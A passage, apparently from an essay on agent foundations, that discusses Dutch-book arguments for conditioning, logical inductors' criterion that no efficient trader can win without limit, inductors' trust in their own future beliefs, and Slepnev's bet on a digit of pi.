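If all five cases hold, the reasoner loses 68 cents on the first ticket and gains 29.6 cents on the second, for a net loss of about 38 cents. If one fails, it loses 4.4 cents. A reasoner that foresaw this would want to make itself condition on the cases, or at least stop itself from selling the ticket.

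The argument applies to a reasoner that knows in advance which propositions it might learn and exactly how it will respond to each. A reasoner that is unsure how it will respond can still plan-endorse a later self that does not simply condition on the five cases.

Taken strictly, the bookmaker's standard is also too demanding for any limited reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues, following Ellery Eells, note that a bookmaker can be certain of winning just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. They therefore require only that no efficient trader can win without limit. A bookmaker may still win money from a logical inductor on a particular H, but can't keep winning forever with the same strategy.

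A logical inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. For an efficiently computable list of sentences φ, its probability for φ, on the assumption that it will later give φ more than 95%, is eventually at least about 95%, even if it now considers φ unlikely. The exact theorem allows for sentences that refer to the reasoner's own future probabilities, since those probabilities can be predictably wrong about such sentences.

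A reasoner's trust in its future beliefs does not always give it a reason to let its future self choose. Slepnev's bet on a digit of pi is an example. Conditioning on the proof would not help in that case, because a reasoner that conditions also becomes certain of the digit.
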